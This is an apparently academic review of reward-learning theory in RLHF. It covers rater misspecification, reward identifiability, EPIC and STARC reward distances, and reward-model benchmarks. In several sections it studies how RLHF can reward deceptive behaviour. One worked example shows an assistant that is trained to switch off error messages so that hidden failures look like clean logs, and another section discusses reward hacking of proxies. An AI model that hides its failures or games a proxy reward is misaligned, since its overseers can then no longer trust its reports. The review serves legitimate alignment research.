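Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They showed that adversarially chosen small biases in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, which fits the worst-case results of Skalse and Abate. But under further assumptions, which Hong et al. consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They checked their results on discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data. They regard the second result as arguably more important, since it would mean that research on human behaviour leads to better inferred rewards.

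In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an analyst who knows how a simulated person is irrational with one who always assumes Boltzmann rationality. This paper is the source of the experiments that Skalse and Abate cite. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, the wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some irrational people were easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the analyst knew how they were irrational. For example, one simulated person looks at most four steps ahead on a grid and heads for a nearby reward because a more distant one is out of view. An analyst who thinks this person can see the whole grid concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

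To use such results in RLHF, an engineer needs a specific account of how raters misjudge a model's work. The most developed one concerns what raters can see.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Someone who rates an AI agent's work may read its final report without seeing every command it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects RLHF. It keeps the Bradley-Terry noise but applies it to what the rater believes happened.

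Let o be what the rater observes, s a possible course of events, and G(s) its return, meaning its total reward. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after observing o. The rater values the observation at the average

(BG)(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

and chooses between observations according to these averages. The probabilities form a belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events.

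Standard RLHF leaves this matrix out. It treats the rater's average as the value of what really happened, so it rewards work that looks good. One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an assistant that installs software and can switch off error messages. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time, and that a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried:

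| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, with error messages on or off | 4 | Success message | 4 |
| Failure, error shown | −3 | Error message | −3 |
| Failure, error hidden | −5 | Empty log | −1 |
| No attempt | 0 | Empty log | −1 |

Attempting the installation has a true average value of 0.5 with error messages on and −0.5 with them off. Based on what the rater sees, the values are 0.5 with them on and 1.5 with them off, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors. This would not happen if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 60% likely.

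Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when the assistant sacrifices too much quality to convince a sceptical rater, for instance by producing long logs that the rater would rather not read. They prove that if standard RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over the best one, the favoured policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the same state always looks the same to the rater. They argue that DPO has the same problem.

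An engineer who knew the belief matrix could look for a G whose averages BG explain the raters' choices, but more than one G might fit. In the example, a success message looks the same whether error messages were on or off. Suppose a rater who sees a success message thinks there is a 10% chance that error messages were off. Raising the value of success with error messages off by 9 and lowering the value of success with them on by 1 leaves the rater's average unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The rater would make the same choices, but success would now be worth 13 with error messages off and 3 with them on. Switching off the messages would then be worth 4 on average and leaving them on would be worth 0, so an engineer with the correct belief matrix could still train the assistant to hide errors.

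Changes to G that average out to zero in this way make up the kernel of B, written ker B. Some of them are impossible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for the states along the way. If im Γ is the set of all functions that are such sums, the theorem states that comparisons determine the return, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

In words, no change except zero is both invisible to the rater and possible as a sum of rewards.

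For an example where the condition holds, suppose the assistant works on two computers. Installation always succeeds on the new one but can fail on the old one, and both outcomes leave an empty log. Skipping the installation leaves a message. Comparisons on the new computer show that success is worth 4 more than skipping. On the old computer, the rater thinks an empty log has a 75% chance of meaning success, and values that log at 2 more than skipping. If success adds the same reward on both computers, the engineer can work out the value of failure even though no rater ever saw one. Failure must be worth 4 less than skipping, because 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

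When comparisons determine the return, small errors in the assumed belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors, but the bound on this error can be weak if the matrix is close to one that leaves the return ambiguous. The bound also assumes that raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two small installation tasks, each with two settings for the beliefs of a synthetic rater. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while RLHF with the belief matrix found it in three. The theory predicted a remaining ambiguity in one of those three, and they attributed that success to luck.

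The tests gave the learning algorithm the exact belief matrix, which nobody has for real raters. People differ in what they believe, and no one forms a belief about every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about the features they care about. Lang continued this work in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

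The 2024 paper clearly uses and cites the theory. It takes its starting point, the case where raters see everything, from Skalse and colleagues, and it also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. However, this isn't use by outsiders to the theory, since Stuart Russell co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model can also fail because raters differ. Engineers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when there is "hidden context", meaning something that affected the choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. Their main result, as summarised by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, is that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by the Borda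 count, a voting rule that here amounts to each reply's average win rate against the others.

Suppose two groups of raters value three replies as follows:

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 0 |
| Reply B | 0 | 10 |
| Reply C | −5 | 5 |

A wins 57% of its comparisons with B, so a reward model trained only on those comparisons gives A the higher score. B has the higher average value, at 4 against 1.8 (if it makes sense to average different people's values at all). If raters also compare A and B with a reply C, which every rater likes less than B, and compare each pair equally often, B gets the higher score even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, so B's average win rate is 71% and A's is 59%.

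Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that raters disagree or that the data lack some context.

Sometimes no single reward function fits the raters' pooled choices. Dong and colleagues describe raters who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Matching each preference requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, but the three gaps must sum to zero because the comparisons form a cycle. This contradiction does not arise if the reward model cannot tell some of the replies apart. On three real preference datasets, they found that the fit was often best when the model distinguished replies at an intermediate level of detail, because finer distinctions exposed more disagreements that no single score can represent.

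Giving each reply a distribution creates a new ambiguity. In the common Gaussian version, reply A has a mean score r(A) and a standard deviation s(A), and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 changes no probability, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that two extra labels per reply remove both ambiguities. The labels, which they call anchors, record whether the reply clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and a reply clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. The low bar must then lie one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

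The proof doesn't explain why anchors would improve rankings, since neither of the two ambiguities affects the order of replies. One likely reason is that the anchors add information that the methods Fang and colleagues compared against didn't have. The anchors came from another reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. If those judges are biased towards long replies, the anchors will be too. Anchors may also help when data is finite, because a network can then fail to separate a reply's mean from its spread. Fang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them.

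### Deciding what should not count

The most direct way to deal with a bias is to specify it explicitly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this for length. ODIN splits the reward model's score into a quality part and a length part, and Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. In both cases, the engineer decides in advance that length is not what people want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

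*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about removing a known bias from a reward model. It assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and reply, and that the engineer has a marker for the unwanted attribute, such as the reply's length. If the marker takes at least two values and affects the unwanted factors strongly enough, an engineer with unlimited data can recover all the information in the factors that are independent of the marker. The reward model then uses only those factors. The method may therefore discard some information about good qualities that depend on the marker, such as thoroughness if thorough answers tend to be long.

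Their second theorem requires several raters but no marker. Each rater's reward depends on some of the factors, and the method keeps the factors that all raters share. This works if every rater cares about all the genuine factors and no bias is common to everyone. As Ng and colleagues point out, a bias that all raters share is indistinguishable from a real preference, so the theorem doesn't help in the earlier example, where all the raters overvalue length.

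Yang and colleagues tried to avoid having to specify the bias. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of a reply into two parts and computes the score from the first part alone. During training, a second predictor is trained to infer the rater's choice from the other part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that each part carries some information.

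Yang and colleagues prove that the first part can capture exactly the factors that determine the reward, assuming data from several environments that differ only in the irrelevant features and a representation that stays the same across them. But they train on a single set of comparisons with no environment labels, so their theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing what it learns. They leave a tighter link between the theorem and the training procedure for future work.

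Their definition of irrelevant features is also a problem, because it covers only features that do not cause the human labels. If raters choose a reply because it is long, length is a cause of the label, and even a method that worked perfectly would keep the preference for length.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

The same ambiguity arises when researchers try to infer what reward a trained language model learned to optimize. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, collected outputs from small models before and after training to make them less toxic, and looked for a reward function that scores the later outputs higher. Many functions do, an ambiguity for which they cite Skalse and colleagues. They propose to reduce it by concentrating on "failures", the pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. For these pairs,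 their method requires the reward to score the better output higher by a larger margin.

They proved that the larger margins shrink the set of acceptable reward functions, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so a function that falls short of the new requirement can usually meet it after rescaling, without changing how it ranks outputs. The smaller set also need not be centred on the true reward.

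In their experiments, Patel and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward using STARC, a metric by Skalse and others that ignores constants and scale. Standard methods had errors of 0.69 and 0.71. The new method reduced these to 0.67 and 0.63 when it could use true toxicity labels to find the failures. When it had to find them without those labels, the errors rose to 0.85 and 0.82, although Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest error. This version was the best at classifying which outputs were toxic, so a reward function can sort examples well while matching the true reward less closely.

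### What the gains measure

All four methods improved on the standard approach in most of their tests:

| Work | Models trained | Test | Standard | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Accuracy on RewardBench (3 billion parameters, trained on the MultiPref data, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 71.7% | 80.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | The same | Accuracy on PPE-P, another benchmark (same model and data) | 59.3% | 58.2% |
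| Ng and colleagues | BERT and GPT-2 | Lowest accuracy with a planted phrase of agreement | 47% | 63% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, mainly 7 billion parameters | Accuracy in dialogue with a planted opening phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same | Correct answers to maths problems after reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | 135 to 410 million parameters | Toxic outputs after retraining on the inferred reward | 9% | 6% |

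Some of these gains are large, but few come from correcting for raters' errors. Ng and colleagues started with pairs in which the preferred reply was the correct one, then added "Yes, you are right" so that agreement went with correctness. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase on 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the others. In both cases the labels were sound, and the risk was that the reward model would learn to reward the phrase instead of quality. The maths problems had checkable answers, and Patel and colleagues used a toxicity classifier in place of people. A method can pass all these tests and still reproduce human raters' actual biases.

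Fang and colleagues come closest to the problem of a misspecified rater model, because they trained on datasets that record real disagreement. When they used their reward models to train a small language model or to pick the best of several replies, those with anchors beat the others. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reply's score helped further. But they evaluated the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, which may have its own biases.

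These papers report experiments rather than deployments, although two have links to large companies. Yupei Yang worked on CausalRM as an intern at Alibaba, which also funded it, and Ignavier Ng did his work as an intern at Amazon. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to deploying CausalRM, which took 6.5 hours to train on the maths data, compared with 6.2 hours for an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues also trained a version with 72 billion parameters.

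Of the four groups, only Patel and colleagues cite the theory as a basis for their method, and they use the half about ambiguity. The other three developed their methods independently of it. Yang and colleagues and Ng and colleagues build on causal representation learning, the study of when hidden causes can be recovered from data. Fang and colleagues build on Thurstone's 1927 statistical model of comparisons.

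## Were the tools built from the theory adopted?

Researchers have adopted these tools mostly for simulated tasks, where someone has already specified the true reward. Each tool computes a distance between two reward functions that measures how differently a system would behave under them. The best-known benchmarks for language-model reward models instead measure how often a reward model scores the better reply higher.

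### Far apart but equivalent

Suppose the true rewards of two replies to a prompt are (3, 1). One reward model scores them (10, 6) and another scores them (1, 3). The Euclidean distance from the true rewards is 8.6 for the first model and 2.8 for the second. Judged by distance, the second model is better, even though it ranks the replies backwards and the first ranks them correctly.

Researchers had usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argued that this takes a lot of computation and can be misleading. If the policy does badly, the reinforcement learning may have failed even though the reward is right. A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour during the test. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer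 A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no training run, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). One computes it in three steps:

1. **Remove potential shaping.** Replace the reward for going from state s to s′ by action a with
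 C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]
 where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping adds 1 to the credit Φ(s), it lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1. It also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1, and since the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel.
2. **Normalise.** Choose a set of steps on which to compare the two reward functions, called the coverage distribution. Over those steps, shift each adjusted reward to a mean of zero and divide it by its standard deviation.
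3. **Measure.** Compute the correlation ρ between the two results. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

They proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, here the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

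Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the best policies take. This upper bound can be very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the theorem improves on that limit only when the distance is below 1/(8K). In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, K can reach 400 under uniform coverage, so the distance would have to be below about 0.0003.

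EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret, so two reward functions can be far apart and still lead to equally good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could give such a bound for every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens, all policies earn the same return, and regret is zero for any reward function.

### STARC

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) obtained a lower bound by defining the distance for one environment. They started from Skalse and Abate's theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a positive scale factor. EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way. A STARC ("standardised reward comparison") metric removes all three differences.

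The simplest way to remove the first two uses V(s), the average return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The adjusted reward of an action is the average, over its possible next states s′, of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

One then divides the adjusted reward function by its overall size and measures the distance to another reward function after the same treatment.

When a language model gives a single reply, nothing follows it, so V(s′) is zero and V(s) is the average reward of the replies to the prompt. The adjustment amounts to subtracting that average:

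| | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Model 1 | (10, 6) | (2, −2) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Model 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Model 1 is now at distance 0 from the true reward. Model 2 is at distance 2 from both, the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Skalse and Abate halve the distance in their later work, so the maximum is 1.

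With many prompts, a STARC metric subtracts a separate average for each prompt. It then divides all the results by the size of the whole reward function, whereas GRPO divides separately for each prompt.

The main theorem bounds regret from both sides. Take any two policies, where the learned reward ranks the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second may lose true return, and the worst-case regret is the largest such loss. If d is the STARC distance and the range is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, then

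L × d ≤ worst-case regret / range ≤ U × d

L and U are positive constants that do not depend on the two reward functions, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC to within constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the difference between reward functions.

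Their experiments were less decisive. They generated small random environments and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC distance and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. They also tried STARC on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves continuously, where they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The true distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it is 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. For a reward function and its exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates ranked the five reward functions correctly, which is enough for choosing between reward models. But someone who didn't know the true distances would take 0.90 to mean that the reward function was seriously wrong.

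### What the language-model benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for the reward models behind chatbots. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, such as working code and the same code with a bug. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the chosen reply higher, with some weighting between categories, and guessing gives 50%.

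*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of *RewardBench*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Neither RewardBench paper cites EPIC or STARC.

Like STARC, accuracy ignores the constant for each prompt and the overall scale of the scores. But it also ignores the relative size of the gaps. Suppose three replies are worth 10, 9 and 0:

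| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Pairs in the right order | STARC distance (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.09 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 |

The two reward models are equally accurate, but model 1 ranks two good replies in the wrong order, while model 2 ranks a worthless reply above a good one. STARC clearly distinguishes the two models, but whether its ranking is useful depends on how the engineer uses the reward model. When all three replies are available, only model 2 picks the best one, A. If the language model rarely writes A, the choice is usually between B and C, and model 2 picks the worthless one.

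One part of RewardBench 2 does take the gaps between scores into account. Its "Ties" prompts have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score 5 and 4, the model passes when the best wrong answer scores 2 and fails when it scores 3.5. Adding a constant to the scores or rescaling them does not affect the result. Malik and colleagues justify the test by arguing that training with a reward model that strongly prefers some correct answers over others would make the language model's answers less varied. Their test has some of STARC's properties, although they did not use STARC.

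Lambert and colleagues also found that few reward models had scores centred on zero, and they left the question of which score distribution is best for training to future work. Part of the answer follows from the theory, in which the centre is arbitrary.

Accuracy is still the usual measure in later work. *Think Twice* (2025) reports it on RewardBench and two similar benchmarks, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports it on both versions of RewardBench.

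### Does accuracy predict what training produces?

A reward model can score nearly every reply in its test data correctly and still ruin the policy trained on it. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of a reference model's replies are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining reply is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 11. The average error is 0.011. If an engineer trains against this reward with a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy writes the worthless reply 96% of the time, because the 10-point gap in reward multiplies that reply's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Doubling β cuts this to 13%, but it also weakens everything useful the policy could learn from the reward model.

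Fluri, Lang and colleagues, including Skalse and Abate, studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. They found similar problems when training includes a penalty like those used in RLHF.

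Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters for language models, adapting a definition of regret from Fluri and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. They then measured what share of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on an imperfect version. If training on the true reward raises the true score by 2 and training on the imperfect one raises it by 1, that share is half.

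The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several replies, and 0.61 when Wen and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which probably made the results less predictable than they would be in practice. On the other hand, their reward models differed only in random label noise, and the biases of real raters are not random.

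They tested other measures, using five replies per prompt. One was the Pearson correlation between the imperfect and true scores, which is the statistic that EPIC turns into a distance.

| Measure, five replies per prompt | Rank correlation with policy quality, best of several | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |

These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the figures, which suggests that knowing the size of the gaps may add little when the errors are random. This isn't a full test of EPIC or STARC.

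Malik and colleagues found a stronger link when reward models were used to pick replies. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each prompt, and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. Benchmark scores predicted the results of PPO training less well. Among reward models suited to the policy, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, results fell sharply, even for reward models with top scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF.

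Benchmark designers know that accuracy has well-documented weaknesses, and they have responded with better test data and checks against real training runs. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes a finding that pessimistic scores, which focus on a reward model's failures, predict the trained policy better than averages do. The idea is similar to the worst-case regret in the STARC theorem.

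### What an engineer would need

The first obstacle to adopting EPIC and STARC is that engineers rarely know the true reward. Both tools measure the distance between two reward functions, and an engineer who trains a chatbot has only the learned one. Wen and colleagues cite both tools and give this reason for not using them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues, likewise notes that such methods need a known reward, while people mostly use reward modelling because they don't have one. This is a good reason for a company training a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to Wen and colleagues' own experiment, in which one of the reward models served as the true reward and they could have computed either distance.

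Gleave and colleagues anticipated the objection and suggested two ways around it. In one, a benchmark's creators would train a reward model on a very large set of human data and use it in place of the true reward. If this model is within ε of the true reward, then a new model's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the trained model. But nobody can verify that the trained model is within ε without the true reward, and more data would not remove the raters' biases.

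They also suggested comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group that agrees. This can fail when the models share a bias, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, whose members all favoured lists.

The second obstacle is choosing which replies to use for the comparison. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering every realistic step, and in their experiments they often used an agent that acts at random. A language model that acts at random writes gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless, and a reward model's scores for them would show little about how it scores real answers. Sampling from a real language model gives sensible replies, but training changes which replies the model writes. The measured distance could then leave out the replies that cause trouble, as in the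 example of the one worthless reply in a thousand.

A version of this problem also arises in robotics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, points out that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. The paper proposes a variant, DARD, that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

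Ignorance of the tools can't fully explain why they are rare in work on chatbots. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, co-wrote the EPIC paper. Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper two years later.

### Where a true reward exists

Most documented uses of the distances are in research code, mostly for simulated control. Gleave and colleagues released their software with their EPIC paper. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) made EPIC part of a training objective, so that an algorithm reduces the distance between two reward functions. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) built EPIC into a loss function for inferring rewards that balance several goals. Both are cited uses in the full sense, because the distance affects what the system learns.

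Patel and colleagues' use of STARC is the clearest case of adoption for language models. They could use it because they had trained the "expert" models themselves and so knew which reward they were trying to recover.

Researchers connected with Anthropic used EPIC in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). The paper compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code for simulated robots, then revises them after seeing how the trained robots behave. Later revisions brought smaller gains, probably because the language model was mostly adjusting the weights of existing terms. An analysis with EPIC distances supports that explanation.

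The same study shows that a written-down reward may not be the true one. Each task came with a reference reward. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. A learned reward at distance 0 from the reference reward would have the same flaw.

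## Who cites the theory, and for what?

Other theorists mostly cite these papers for results they then extend. When people who write about RLHF cite the theory at all, they tend to do so for a warning or a definition, and they make little use of the theorems.

### Theorists extending each other's results

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues asked whether any environments allow an observer to work out someone's reward function from their behaviour, and if so, which ones. They wanted to understand real decision makers and reason about what they would do in other circumstances, a goal closer to economics than to training chatbots. Later that year, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch generalised some of these results in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

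Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator who trades off reward against keeping their behaviour random. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and let λ be the weight that the demonstrator puts on randomness. Every reward function that explains the behaviour then has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v gives each state a number, and E is the average over the possible next states s′. Even an observer who knows π, λ and γ exactly can choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward function. This is the ambiguity of potential shaping again.

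Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. For example, suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 turns left and right equally often at a junction. The two turns may earn the same reward and lead to equally good places. Or the left turn may earn 9 more and lead to a place worth 10 less, which cancels out because 0.9 × 10 = 9. If a road closure then sends both turns to the same place, the driver still turns each way half the time in the first case, but turns left almost every time in the second (with λ = 1). Demonstrations from one environment under two different discount factors also determine the reward up to a constant, though it is hard to see how anyone would collect those from a person.

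### A case against demonstrations

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Cao and colleagues together with Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that rewards generally can't be robustly identified from demonstrations. This is the first of four difficulties with IRL that they list before discussing the advantages of interactive feedback such as comparisons. The others are that good demonstrations may not be available, that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

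Here the theory serves as motivation for RLHF. This is a fair use of the paper by Cao and colleagues, but it draws only on the less original part, the observation that demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. They credit that observation to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. Their own contribution was to describe the ambiguity exactly and show what further data would remove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem fits the argument less well, because it covers all behaviour, including answering a question about two replies. Kaufmann and colleagues write that interactive feedback can use well-chosen queries to separate preferences from irrelevant noise. This works for random noise, because repeated questions average it out, but not for a bias the raters share, such as the one toward longer replies. Skalse and colleagues showed in their work on identifiability that comparisons leave less of the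 reward undetermined than demonstrations do under the standard behavioural models, but that advantage depends on the models being right.

The survey mentions the worries that an agent could manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise, and that it could learn to exploit errors in human judgement. For the first it cites a 2020 paper that Armstrong wrote with Jan Leike and others, and for the second a paper that Mindermann wrote with Richard Ngo and Lawrence Chan. Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore informed the survey's discussion of RLHF through work other than their Occam's razor theorem.

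The survey's scope also limits how much of the theory it can use. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on interactive feedback and leave out pure IRL, which most of the misspecification theorems are about. The survey runs to more than 50 pages and covers partial identifiability in one short subsection.

### The definition of reward hacking

In their introduction, Kaufmann and colleagues cite the identifiability literature once and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) three times. The latter gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a system scores well on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, but does badly by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if changing the policy to increase the expected proxy reward never decreases the expected true reward.

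This is a very demanding condition. Suppose three replies have these rewards:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that always writes B has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 9, while a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time scores 5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 4 and lowers the true reward by 4, so the proxy is hackable even though it ranks the replies correctly.

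The paper's main theorem shows that if policies can mix actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions treats all policies as equally good. Apart from that trivial case, the proxy must be in the true reward's equivalence class under the stricter of Skalse and Abate's two standards. The proxy in the example would be unhackable if the language model had to give the same reply every time, because the only policies would then be "always A", "always B" and "always C".

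The theorem is less informative about where training ends up, because the definition rules out a loss between any two policies, including pairs that no training run would visit. An engineer who fully maximised this proxy, for example, would get a model that always writes A, which is also best by the true reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues don't use any of this. They cite the paper twice alongside an informal description of reward hacking, in which agents exploit loopholes or maximise the specified reward in ways the designer didn't intend, and once when arguing that human feedback helps to avoid safety problems from misaligned rewards. The theorem doesn't specifically support that argument, since it applies equally to hand-written reward functions and ones learned from raters.

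A definition would be cited more widely than a theorem about identifiability because anyone who mentions reward hacking needs a reference for the term, whereas someone can mention that a constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula without one. Citing the definition also takes only half a sentence and doesn't require taking a position on the mathematics.

### How much depends on the citation

Works on RLHF and reward models range from those whose method needs a result to those that cite nothing from the literature in question:

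| Work | Theory cited | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues, on raters who see only part of what happened | Skalse and colleagues on identifiability; Armstrong and Mindermann | The identifiability result is the starting point for new theorems |
| Patel and colleagues, on recovering a trained model's reward | Skalse and colleagues on identifiability; STARC | Motivates the method and measures its error |
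| Wen and colleagues, on evaluating reward models | EPIC; STARC | Explains why the tools don't suit the task |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Cao and colleagues; Armstrong and Mindermann | One reason to prefer feedback to demonstrations |
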